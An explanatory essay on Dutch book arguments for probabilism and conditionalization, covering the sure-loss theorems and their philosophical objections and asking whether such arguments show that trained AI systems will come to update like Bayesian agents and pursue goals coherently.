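# Do Dutch book arguments show that trained AI systems will update like Bayesian agents?

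## The argument from sure loss, and what it is said to show about trained models

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent at the agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Philosophers use these to argue that a rational agent's beliefs must obey the laws of probability, and that the agent must revise them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey introduced the argument in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability", and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. In this literature, an agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them. Since 2008, some writers on artificial intelligence have applied the argument to machines. They infer that capable AI systems will come to update like Bayesian agents and pursue goals coherently, because a system that did otherwise would keep needlessly losing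 things it values.

Nobody is sure where the name "Dutch book" comes from. In his survey *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek finds the phrase in print by 1955 and treats the usual story, about shrewd Dutch merchants in the seventeenth century, as speculation.

### Credences, prices and a losing pair of tickets

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Somebody with a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads thinks heads exactly as likely as not. To get from beliefs to bets, the argument uses a unit bet: a ticket that pays 1 if a stated proposition is true and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a ticket is the average of its possible payoffs, with each payoff weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about. For a unit bet on A and an agent with credence p in A, that gives

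expected value = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

The ticket is therefore worth p to the agent, and p is the agent's betting price. The agent will buy the ticket for less than p or sell it for more, and is indifferent at exactly p. It considers a bet at that price fair because the expected gain is zero.

This link between belief and price is an assumption, and it fails in simple cases. In Hájek's example, a person who needs one more dollar for the bus home may gamble at terrible odds to get it, so the price they accept reflects their need for the fare rather than their belief about the outcome. To avoid this problem, theorists usually assume that the agent values every extra unit of money equally, or they let the tickets pay out in units of value. Hájek points out that the standard method of defining units of value already comes with an argument that the agent acts on probabilities, so the Dutch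 book argument adds little.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. A bettor sells it both tickets at the agent's own prices, for a total of 1.1. Exactly one ticket will pay out.

| | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Ticket on not-A, bought for 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Each purchase looks fair to the agent, but the agent loses 0.1 on the pair whether or not A is true. The bettor doesn't need to know anything about A. If the credences were 0.4 and 0.5 instead, the bettor would buy both tickets from the agent for 0.9 and collect 1. The bettor can guarantee a profit unless the two prices sum to 1.

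### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem generalizes the example. If an agent's betting prices break any of the axioms of probability, there is a Dutch book at those prices. In their simplest form, the axioms are that no proposition has a negative probability, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that the probability of "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true, is the sum of their probabilities. Philosophers call credences that satisfy these axioms coherent.

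In two of the cases, a single ticket is enough to guarantee a loss. An agent that prices a ticket at −0.2 will pay somebody 0.2 to take it, and may also owe the holder 1. An agent that prices a ticket on a logical truth at 0.9 will sell it for 0.9 and then have to pay out 1. Exploiting a violation of the sum rule takes three tickets.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no Dutch book exists if the prices obey the axioms. An agent whose prices obey the axioms assigns every fair bet an expected gain of zero. Expected gains add up, so any finite bundle of fair bets also has an expected gain of zero. A bundle that lost in every possible case would have a negative expected gain, so no finite bundle of fair bets can do so.

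The argument depends on the converse theorem, which people who present it often leave out. If coherent agents were open to sure losses too, the danger would be no reason to become coherent. Hájek compares this to the fact that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule, since people who follow it die too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that Kemeny and Lehman's converse theorem covers only certain bets, and that an agent with coherent credences may still face a Dutch book for breaking some other rule, such as one about updating.

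These results are mathematical, and Hájek challenges neither theorem. To draw a conclusion about rationality, a defender of the argument must add the premises that credences match betting prices, that the existence of a Dutch book actually exposes the agent to loss, and that such exposure is irrational. Most of the dispute is about these premises.

### Updating and choosing

The two-ticket book is synchronic: the bettor places both bets at one time. It therefore puts no limit on how the agent gets from Monday's credences to Tuesday's, provided that each day's are coherent. The Bayesian answer to that question is conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing more, the agent's new credence in A should equal its old credence in A given E:

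P₁(A) = P₀(A given E) = P₀(A and E) / P₀(E), where P₀(E) is above 0.

Suppose that an agent has a credence of 0.4 that clouds will gather by noon, and 0.3 that they will gather by noon and rain will follow. If it sees the clouds and learns nothing else, its credence in rain should become 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. Writers on AI mean this behaviour when they predict that a system will update by Bayes' rule. Support for it comes from a separate theorem about diachronic Dutch books, whose bets are spread over time. Hájek credits this theorem to the philosopher David Lewis, and Brian Skyrms proved the converse.

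Choice brings in a second set of numbers. A utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and the expected-utility rule is to pick the act a with the highest value of

EU(a) = the sum, over every possible state s of the world, of P(s) × U(outcome of a in s).

An agent with a credence of 0.75 in rain might assign carrying an umbrella a utility of 6 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't, and leaving it at home a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Carrying it has an expected utility of 6.5 and leaving it 2.5, so the agent carries it. The calculation uses both credences, which represent how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, and utilities, which represent how much the agent wants it. The Dutch book theorem concerns only the credences.

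### How the argument reached AI

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference lecture, argued that learning and self-improvement would lead almost every sufficiently powerful AI system to the same architecture. Its original design would not matter, because neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all face the same pressures. The argument rests on a theorem from economics. As Omohundro read it, any agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, or it can be exploited, meaning that it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles. An adversary can do similar damage with what Omohundro called "dutch bets".

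Omohundro named several forces that should remove such weaknesses, including market rivals that make money from them and competing species that take advantage of them. These forces act only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI would also examine its own structure for every possible vulnerability and remove those it could fix without too much effort. Omohundro uses this step to extend the argument from actual losses to merely possible ones, but it presupposes a system that can inspect and rewrite itself. In a model without that ability, training would have to remove the weaknesses by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it scores better on some measure.

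Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, gives a version closer to that case, without a bookmaker, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Somebody who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails 0.7 will value a promise of 0.8 apples on either result at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, and so will trade a whole apple for a certain 0.8 of one. This is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available option, here keeping the apple, does better in every case. Yudkowsky grants that none of these demonstrations is a proof and refers the reader to harder theorems for the real support. He concludes that if people never see an advanced AI following a dominated strategy, then probabilities and expected utility are the best interim guess at how it will look to them, at least approximately.

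Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on a site of explanatory essays about AI and mathematics, proposes how training could make systems appear coherent. Strong and general optimization should remove any behaviour that is plainly worse than an alternative that takes little computation to find. In reinforcement learning, for instance, where training rewards a system for good outcomes, the system should get more reward once it stops giving up resources only to end up where it started. The article again makes a claim only about appearances, which is that humans will not be able to predict any large violation of coherence in advance. It allows that optimization might overlook some particular incoherence, or that an incoherence might not hurt the system's performance. It adds that developers might build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal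 of computing power and then keep it from modifying itself. The article also advises against any safety plan that would fail if advanced systems turned out not to be Bayesian.

### The inference, step by step

Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

1. An agent that breaks the probability axioms, or that updates by some rule other than conditionalization, is open to a sure loss.
2. Openness to a sure loss is a defect, even if the loss never comes.
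3. Training removes the defect.
4. A system without the defect updates by Bayes' rule, or so nearly that people cannot tell the difference.
5. Such a system also pursues goals coherently, choosing as if it maximized expected utility.

Only the first claim is a theorem, and it depends on assumptions about how agents bet. Whether a merely possible loss is a defect is a philosophical question. The claim that training removes the possibility of such a loss is empirical, and neither Omohundro's talk nor Yudkowsky's essay reports a test of it. *AI prediction case study 5* contains a critique of Omohundro which points out that the expected-utility theorem does not directly imply that anything will drive an AI to become an expected-utility maximizer.

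Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), sets out the conditions needed for a possible loss to make a system change itself. The system must be able to detect its incoherence, which may be hard if it lies in a logical relation among many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must move the system towards coherence, and the system must be able to alter its own preferences. An outside party, such as the developers, could meet similar conditions. Grace concludes that some pressure towards coherence exists, but that it may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

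The claim about goals has the further problem that Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's credences but not its preferences, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley notes in *There are no coherence theorems*. The traveller who circles between cities has perfectly good credences but is caught in a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it with something it likes less than what it began with. Expected utility and probability need separate arguments, one of which could succeed even if the other fails, though Yudkowsky calls them "a package deal".

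### A loss that may never happen

The agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A loses only once somebody has placed the bets and settled them, and, as Hájek points out, an agent who sees such offers coming can turn them all down. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter answered this kind of objection in 1976 by considering forced bets, in which the agent must post prices and an opponent then chooses the stakes and the side. Incoherent prices are plainly a bad idea against an opponent who is out to win. But that is a rule for posting prices, and an agent's prices can differ from its beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent who must price a ticket on a statement that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 invites a sure loss, so the agent may do better to post a blind guess of 0 or 1, even though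 its evidence supports a confidence somewhere in between.

An agent can also refuse only some bets. It might buy a ticket on A only at 0.4 or less and sell one only at 0.7 or more, with corresponding limits of 0.3 and 0.6 for not-A. No bettor can make a Dutch book against it, but it has no single price, and so no single credence, for either proposition. Hájek gives the extreme version, an agent that never pays more than 0 for a unit bet and never sells one for less than 1, which is immune to every Dutch book. Training that penalized only sure losses would penalize neither extreme caution nor coherent credences. It would have to penalize missed gains as well to push a system towards coherent credences.

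Ramsey suggested a defence that does not depend on anybody betting. An agent that breaks the axioms values the same thing differently under different descriptions. For example, the two tickets together guarantee a payment of 1, but the agent prices them at 1.1. Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed this reading, in which the bookmaker only illustrates an inconsistency that already exists. This is probably the better defence of the axioms as a standard for rational belief, although it assumes that the agent's prices for single tickets determine its price for the pair. It gives much less support to a claim about trained models, because training responds to scores, and an inconsistency that never leads to a worse result does not affect the score.

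A system open to sure loss may never meet a clever bettor. Hájek observes that a visitor to Venice faces the possibility of a painful death there, which is hardly a reason to stay away, since what matters is how likely it is. But the bettor does not have to be clever, because a fool or a well-wisher could offer the ruinous combination of bets by accident. There may not even be a bettor. Omohundro's traveller has no opponent, and Yudkowsky remarks that the money lost in such cases can stand for wasted time, which nobody else gains. Ordinary circumstances can therefore cause the same kind of loss as a bookmaker, but how often they do depends on the system's surroundings and can't be derived from a theorem.

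Hájek raises the most surprising objection, which is that the prices that open an agent to a sure loss also open it to a sure gain. If the agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 sells both tickets instead of buying them, it collects 1.1, pays out 1, and keeps 0.1 whatever happens. An agent with coherent prices has no such opportunity in fair bets. By the same reasoning as before, one ought to violate the axioms, so Hájek's "Czech Book" argument seems to cancel the Dutch one.

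Hájek repairs the argument by supposing that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones, which breaks the symmetry. A coherent agent with a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A will buy both tickets if someone offers them at 0.45 each, and it makes a sure 0.1. Any agent can now make a sure gain, but only incoherent agents are open to a sure loss. This saves the argument about rationality, but it doesn't settle which side of a bet an agent will actually be offered. If the agent's environment offered it both sides of its 1.1 pair equally often, it would break even on average, and training would have no net loss to act on. The pressure towards coherence therefore depends on something that regularly offers the agent the losing side, as a competitor would.

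Sure losses can also be trivial next to ordinary mistakes. Hájek notes that anyone would be better off accepting a certain loss of a penny than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. An agent with coherent credences may put 0.99 on a falsehood and lose nearly the whole stake, while a well-informed agent whose credences sum to 1.01 loses a hundredth of the stake. If training acts on total losses, it may well correct ignorance long before incoherence.

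Judging a real system by this argument requires settling several questions in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier. The first is whether an agent that accepts each ticket must also accept the pair, since the two-ticket book works only if it must. The next are whether bets spread over time guarantee a loss for an agent that updates by another rule, whether an agent that foresees the loss can avoid it, and whether the change of belief was a fault at all. After these comes the problem that no physical system has the computing power to check all its credences against one another. Only then is it worth asking whether training penalizes exploitable behaviour, and what measurements show about how coherent current models' stated probabilities are and how the models revise them. Goals come last, because they require a separate argument about whether avoiding exploitation requires a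 utility function, and evidence on whether trained models have stable goals at all.

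## Check whether the bets can be combined into one loss

An agent can find every bet in a Dutch book acceptable on its own and still turn down the set. To rule this out, the argument needs the package principle, which says that an agent who finds each of several bets acceptable must find them acceptable together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, puts it in terms of prices: an agent that ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. The Dutch book theorem doesn't supply this rule, because it covers only what the bets pay in total and not what that total is worth to the agent.

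### A book of three tickets

Dutch books that use only one bet don't need a rule for combining bets. The difficulty starts with the sum rule, which philosophers call additivity.

Suppose A and B exclude each other, and an agent has a credence of 0.4 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.7 in "A or B", where additivity would require 0.8. A bettor sells the agent tickets on A and on B, and buys from it a ticket on "A or B", all at the agent's own prices.

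| | A is true | B is true | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Ticket on B, bought for 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Ticket on "A or B", sold for 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If A or B is true, the agent collects 1 on one of its tickets and owes 1 on the ticket it sold. If neither is true, no ticket pays out. The agent spent 0.8 and received 0.7 at the start, so it loses 0.1 in every case.

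The package principle implies that the agent should be willing to pay 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1 for the whole set, which pays nothing whatever happens. But the agent can instead value the tickets on A and B as a pair. Together they pay 1 if "A or B" is true and 0 otherwise, so the pair is worth 0.7 to the agent, its credence in "A or B", and costs 0.8. Once the agent holds the ticket on A, it will pay no more than 0.3 for the ticket on B, so it refuses to buy it at 0.4.

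The bettor gains nothing by changing the order. Suppose the agent first sells the ticket on "A or B" for 0.7. If it then buys a ticket on A, it will owe 1 if B is true and nothing otherwise, a debt it values at 0.4. Because the ticket on A cuts the debt from 0.7 to 0.4, the agent values the ticket at 0.3 and won't pay 0.4 for it. In general, an agent that judges trades by its total position accepts only trades that don't lower the value it places on that position. If it starts with nothing and counts a certain loss as worse than nothing, it can't end up with a certain loss.

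### Why a package may differ in value from its parts

The philosopher Frederic Schick made this objection to Dutch book arguments in 1986. *Begging the Question and Bayesians* (Weatherson 1999) explains it by comparison with complementary goods, such as a compact disc, which is worth more to somebody who owns a player. Similarly, if somebody already holds a ticket on A, a ticket on B is worth their credence in "A or B" minus their credence in A, which may differ from their credence in B. In the example, that is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so owning one ticket makes the other worth less.

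Owning one ticket can also make the other worth more. Weatherson discusses a puzzle about an urn that holds 30 yellow balls and 60 that are red or black in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on yellow than on red, but on "red or black" than on "black or yellow". Dempster-Shafer theory, a rival to the Bayesian account of evidence, allows these preferences. With no evidence about how the 60 balls divide, a person may have a credence of 0 in red, 0 in black and 2/3 in "red or black". They would pay nothing for a ticket on red or a ticket on black alone, but up to 2/3 for the two together.

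People who hold this view reject additivity because of how they think evidence works, and they have a principled reason to reject the package principle too. Weatherson doesn't defend their theory, which has its own problems, particularly with updating. But an argument for additivity has to persuade people who doubt additivity, and it can't do that by assuming that tickets on A and on B never affect each other's value.

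The package principle can also fail for an agent whose credences are coherent. Susan Vineberg, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Dutch books, describes a man with 4 dollars who needs 2 of them for the bus home. He might accept either of two 2-dollar bets for the chance to win the price of a newspaper, but he won't accept both, because if he lost both he would have to walk. His last 2 dollars are worth more to him than the 2 before them. The problem comes from what he needs the money for, so paying him in something else might solve it. That would not answer Schick's objection, which concerns the credences themselves.

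### Attempts to repair the argument

The usual remedy for cases like the bus fare is to pay out in units of value instead of dollars. Weatherson mentions a practical version that Leonard Savage proposed in 1954, in which people bet in lottery tickets. In a draw for a single prize, the hundredth ticket adds as much to the chance of winning as the first did. This would solve the bus passenger's problem, provided he values chances of the prize in proportion to their size. Vineberg objects that units of value aren't an objective commodity, and that the method still assumes that they add up. Paying in units of value also wouldn't change the choice of the agent with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. That agent already values every unit equally, and it refuses the pair because a total of 0.8 is more than 0.7.

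Brad Armendt argued in 1993 that an incoherent agent has "divided-mind" inconsistency, meaning that it gives conflicting evaluations to the same option. Tickets on A and on B amount to a ticket on "A or B". An agent that values the "A or B" ticket at 0.7 values the pair at 0.8 only if it adds up the separate prices. If it values the pair at 0.7 too, its evaluations don't conflict. Armendt held that the assumption of additive values is generally met and is appropriate for the argument's purposes, while Vineberg replies that it requires more than having degrees of confidence. Vineberg also notes that some incoherent agents, such as one that gives every proposition the same credence, don't give two different values to the same thing.

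In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) tries to make the argument without equating a degree of belief with a willingness to bet. He rejects that equation because a creature with no preferences could still have defective beliefs. On his view, a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair. A credence of 2/3, for example, justifies regarding a bet at 2 to 1 as fair, other things being equal, even if the agent has good reasons not to take it. If somebody can use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds, and if one set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs.

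Patrick Maher replied in 1997 that the argument needs a further premise, that credences which sanction each of two bets also sanction their sum. This is the package principle applied to justification instead of willingness to pay. Without this premise, the agent's credences in the example sanction three trades but not the combination that loses 0.1. Weatherson agrees with Maher and adds that, given what "sanction" means here, the extra premise is additivity itself, so the argument assumes its conclusion. Weatherson objects similarly to Maher's preferred alternative, which derives probabilities from axioms about preferences.

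Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, answers that the argument concerns sets of odds and never included the premise about sums. Christensen accepts that bets can affect each other's value. For example, someone who has just been served a roast duck will not pay much for the chance of another. To exclude such cases, Christensen turns to "simple agents", who care only about money and value each dollar equally. If a simple agent's beliefs sanction a set of odds that guarantees a loss, the beliefs don't fit together. Christensen thinks this would appeal even to people with no opinion about additivity. Since the fault lies in the beliefs, agents with the same beliefs but more complicated values should have it too.

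This is a reasonable way to persuade the undecided, but it doesn't answer Schick. The agent with credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 can be a simple agent. It can value the dollars from one ticket the same whether or not the other pays, and still price the pair at 0.7. Christensen needs the intuition that bets that are fair separately must be fair together when the winnings from one don't affect the value of the winnings from the other. A follower of Dempster-Shafer theory doesn't share that intuition.

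Vineberg has two other objections to the simple-agent argument, which Christensen made again in a 2004 book. First, beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so a bad result in simple agents doesn't show that the beliefs alone are at fault, or that the same beliefs would be a fault in agents with different preferences. Second, the "Czech Book" applies here too, because a simple agent would do better to stay incoherent if bettors always offered it the winning side.

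Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, tries to build the separate pricing into an agent's desires. For any incoherent agent X, Schwarz imagines a counterpart Y with the same credences that cares only about the money it will make on the current transaction. Y buys the tickets on A and on B, sells the ticket on "A or B" and loses 0.1. Its desires are odd but not irrational, and it always maximizes expected utility, so its credences must be irrational. X has the same credences, and whether beliefs are rational shouldn't depend on what the believer wants, so X's credences are irrational too.

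Schwarz limits the bets to propositions whose credences don't shift as the trades go through. This rules out "I will make no bets today", for example, because buying the ticket makes it false. The main difficulty, which Schwarz admits, is the premise that Y acts irrationally by making choices that add up to a sure loss. Y doesn't care about the sum, only about getting a fair deal on each of three occasions, and it judged each deal fair. If Schwarz instead supposed that Y cared about its overall winnings, the sure loss would clearly be a mistake, but nothing would explain why Y accepts each deal. Schwarz adds that this objection doesn't seem to arise for Dutch books against non-Bayesian updating, as Brian Skyrms showed in 1993.

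None of these repairs shows that every agent must obey the package principle. The best of them, Schwarz's, works by describing an agent that considers each transaction in isolation, and people can check whether a real system does this.

### What the price of a single ticket takes for granted

The philosopher Brian Hedden found a problem one step earlier, in the premise that an agent's price for a ticket equals its credence. An agent that buys a ticket on A for x gains 1 − x if A is true and loses x if A is false. If it weights each result by its credence in that result, then

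expected gain = P(A) × (1 − x) − P(not-A) × x,

which is zero when x = P(A) / (P(A) + P(not-A)). If P(A) is above 0, this price matches the agent's credence in A only if its credences in A and not-A sum to 1. Hedden calls that condition Negation Coherence. It follows from the probability axioms, so, as Vineberg points out, the betting premise already contains a good part of what the argument is meant to prove.

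This changes the two-ticket book, in which the agent had a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A. By Hedden's formula, the agent should pay 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.545, for the ticket on A, and 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.455, for the ticket on not-A. Those prices sum to 1, so the sure loss disappears. In the three-ticket book, the formula leaves all three prices unchanged if the agent has a credence of 0.6 in not-A, 0.6 in not-B and 0.3 in "neither". Only the objection about packages could then prevent the sure loss.

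Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, finds intuitions both for and against the view that an incoherent agent should set prices by Hedden's formula. Somebody with a credence of 0.99 in a proposition and also 0.99 in its negation would be foolish to pay £98 for a ticket that pays £100, and the formula sensibly allows at most £50. But two people might both have a credence of 0 that it will stay dry, while one has a credence of 0.01 in rain and the other 0.99. Under the formula, both should be willing to pay up to £100 for a £100 ticket on rain, but surely the person with a credence of 0.01 may refuse to pay that much.

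Pettigrew's more important point is that avoiding Dutch books is not enough, because an incoherent agent can still make a plainly bad choice between just two options. His method for constructing such choices works on the example agent. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.3 in "neither" and must choose between two contracts.

| | A is true | B is true | Neither is true | Expected value to the agent |
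|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 0.7 × 10.5 + 0.3 × 10.4 = 10.47 |
| Contract 2 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0.4 × 10.0 + 0.4 × 9.9 + 0.3 × 9.8 = 10.90 |

The agent prefers Contract 2 even though Contract 1 pays more in every case. Contract 1 pays the same whether A or B is true, so the agent values it using its credence in "A or B". It values Contract 2 using its separate credences in A and B, which add up to more. Pettigrew proves that an agent choosing by expected utility is sure to avoid this mistake in every possible choice only if its credences sum to the same positive total however it divides up the possibilities. This agent's credences sum to 1 over "A or B" and "neither", but to 1.1 over A, B and "neither".

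So the package objection defeats the standard Dutch book, but incoherence can still do harm. An agent that already owned Contract 1 would swap it for Contract 2 and lose at least 0.5 for certain in a single trade. It could avoid this by always using the finest division of cases, but then its credence of 0.7 in "A or B" would not affect its choices, and it would behave like an agent with coherent credences.

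### Testing a system

The three tickets can be used to test whether a deployed model prices each offer alone or prices its total position. A tester first asks the model for its prices on A, on B and on "A or B", each in a fresh session. Suppose the answers are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7. The tester then starts a session whose record shows that the model has already bought the ticket on A, and asks what it would pay for the ticket on B. An answer of 0.4 suggests that the model prices each offer alone, and an answer of 0.3 suggests that it prices its total position.

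The tester should then ask again about "A or B" in the same session. A model that has seen the related questions together might raise its answer to 0.8. In that case, 0.4 is the right price for the ticket on B under either method, and no sure loss remains. Prices may also vary between conversations for unrelated reasons, so one round of questions isn't enough.

Independent sessions price each offer alone. Imagine an insurer that uses a model to trade cover against late deliveries, where A is a delay of up to a week and B is a longer one. One session buys reinsurance against short delays for 0.4, another buys reinsurance against long delays for 0.4, and a third sells a customer cover against any delay for 0.7. The company loses 0.1 on every such set of trades, even without a clever bettor. Philosophers can dispute whether a rational agent must add up its prices, but the company bears the combined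 loss either way. Each session is close to Schwarz's imaginary Y, except that it ignores the total because it lacks the information to calculate it.

Shared memory gives the model a record of earlier trades, but the record protects the company only if it changes the next price the model will pay. A model instructed to judge each offer on its own merits may read the whole record and still pay 0.4 for the second ticket. When sessions run at the same time, the record can also lack trades from the other sessions until it updates. The bets may or may not combine into one loss in a system like this, and the price it will pay for the second ticket is the best evidence of which.

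A portfolio-level controller is a program that approves or blocks trades according to their effect on everything the system holds. For trades that go through it, the system prices its total position. The controller can stop the three-ticket loss without using any probabilities. It only has to be told that A and B exclude each other, list the possible cases, and check that the third trade would leave the company down 0.1 in all of them. The model's credences stay at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, and the loss can't train the model to change them because it never happens. If the controller instead ranks whole positions by expected value, using the model's credences, it may approve the swap from Contract 1 to Contract 2. It should therefore also compare the old and new positions case by case, and block any trade that leaves the company worse off in all of them.

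## Build the bets against a non-Bayesian updating plan

If an agent prices its total position, trades alone can't lead it into a sure loss. But the agent may revise its credences between trades, and the value of its position can then fall without a trade. David Lewis used this possibility in a Dutch book against agents that plan to update by a rule other than conditionalization. He wrote the proof as a seminar handout at Princeton in 1972, as Pettigrew recounts in the blog post *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization*. The philosopher Paul Teller published it the next year, crediting Lewis, whose own version came out only in the late 1990s.

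### Four tickets

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in A given E, and so 0.4 in "A and E". It will soon find out whether E is true. If it learns E, it plans to move to a credence of 0.6 in A, although conditionalization requires 0.8. The bettor sells the agent three tickets today and, if E is true, buys one ticket from it later. Each price is fair by the agent's credences at the time of the trade.

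| Ticket | What it pays | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "A and E", bought today | 1 if A and E are both true | 0.4 |
| Refund ticket, bought today | 0.8 if E is false | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Small ticket on E, bought today | 0.2 if E is true | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Ticket on A, sold later if the agent learns E | 1 if A is true | 0.6 |

The agent's gains and losses are then:

| | E and A are true | E is true, A is false | E is false |
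|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "A and E" | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Refund ticket | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Small ticket on E | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Ticket on A | −0.4 | +0.6 | no trade |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The ticket on "A and E" and the refund ticket cost 0.8 together. In effect, the agent pays 0.8 for a ticket on A and gets its money back if E is false. If E is true, it sells the ticket back for 0.6 and loses 0.2. The small ticket costs 0.1 and pays 0.2 if E is true, so with all three tickets the agent loses 0.1 whether or not E is true.

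If p is the credence in A that the agent plans to adopt on learning E, and p is too low, the general formula is

guaranteed loss = (P₁(A given E) − p) × P₁(E).

Here that is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If p is too high, the bettor reverses the trades on A. An agent that planned to move to 0.9 would sell the ticket on "A and E" and the refund ticket, buy a small ticket on E, and later buy a ticket on A for 0.9. It would lose 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The loss from a bad plan is small when the agent thinks the evidence is unlikely. If its credence in E were 0.01, an error of 0.2 would lose it only 0.002 for each ticket on A.

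In *Coherence*, Skyrms traces the loss to an inconsistency in the agent's prices. The agent can bet on A on the condition that E is true either by placing a conditional bet now or by setting money aside and betting on A later if E comes true. It prices the bet at 0.8 if it bets now and at 0.6 if it waits.

Schick's objection about packages doesn't protect an agent whose credences are coherent at each time. Such an agent values tickets together at the sum of their separate prices, and no trade lowers the value of its total position when it makes the trade. The value drops when the agent learns whether E is true. If E is true, the agent holds a ticket on A that it now values at 0.6 and is owed 0.2 from the small ticket, but it paid 0.9 for everything. It therefore values its position at −0.1 even before the last sale. Refusing to sell would avoid a certain loss only by keeping a gamble the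 agent considers equally bad.

Skyrms proved the converse theorem in 1987, that no such book exists against an agent that has coherent credences and plans to conditionalize. Skyrms (1993) explains in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* that any result a bettor can get by trading with such an agent at both times is also available by trading today alone. Suppose the bettor plans to buy a ticket on A for 0.8 if E turns out to be true. The bettor could instead buy a ticket on "A and E" today for 0.4, and sell the agent a ticket that pays 0.8 if E is true, also for 0.4. As under the original plan, the bettor breaks even if E is false, and has in effect paid 0.8 for a ticket on A if E is true. Every strategy therefore reduces to a set of bets at today's coherent prices, and no finite set of those can guarantee the agent a loss.

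### The bettor must know the plan

A rational agent can change its mind and end up with bets that are certain to lose money. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes an agent with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition, who pays 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true. New evidence then lowers its credence to 0.4, and it buys a ticket on the negation for 0.6. It has spent 1.2 and will collect 1. But nobody could have counted on the second purchase, because the evidence might have raised the agent's credence instead. A Dutch book requires a betting strategy that someone who knows no more than the agent could write down in full at the start.

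Lewis's bettor needs to know the planned credence to do that. The bettor has to sell the first tickets if the agent will move to 0.6 and buy them if it will move to 0.9, and the size of the error determines how much the small ticket pays. Skyrms therefore makes the agent's updating rule public knowledge and defines it as a function that gives new prices for each possible observation. The theorem applies to the agent's present credences together with this function, not merely to a pair of credences held at different times.

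According to Vineberg, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that no betting strategy guarantees a profit unless the agent has committed itself in advance to breaking the rule in a particular way. An agent with no plan escapes this book even if it ends up at 0.6. In *Laws and Symmetry*, van Fraassen says he thinks such an agent can be perfectly rational. In his view, people normally just accommodate new evidence, but they may also adopt a new hypothesis that neither the evidence nor their earlier opinions required. Skyrms, who defends the theorem, agrees that it doesn't show that anyone must have an updating rule.

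The bettor may be able to exploit an agent even if it isn't certain to follow its plan. Vineberg explains that if the agent has a definite credence that it will make the planned change, the bettor can add a side bet that wins if the agent does something else. An agent can foresee the final sale and consider refusing the first three tickets, but that raises a separate question about foresight.

Pettigrew's blog post states the rule for plans for a similar reason. Plan Conditionalization applies when the agent's evidence will be one of a known list of propositions. For each proposition E on the list with a credence above 0, the agent should plan to respond to learning E by adopting its present credences conditional on E. An agent can satisfy this rule and still disavow its old credences before the evidence arrives, perhaps because it decides that they gave too little weight to how well a hypothesis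 explains things. Pettigrew sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind like this.

*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) sets out the further premises needed to get from plans to actual changes of belief. The usual argument assumes that an agent always knows what evidence it might receive, that rationality requires it to plan for every possible item of evidence, and that rationality requires it to carry out the plan when the evidence arrives. Philosophers have denied each of these assumptions, and Pettigrew denies the last. A shorter argument assumes only that the agent has dispositions to update in certain ways, so that any change in its beliefs results from one of them.

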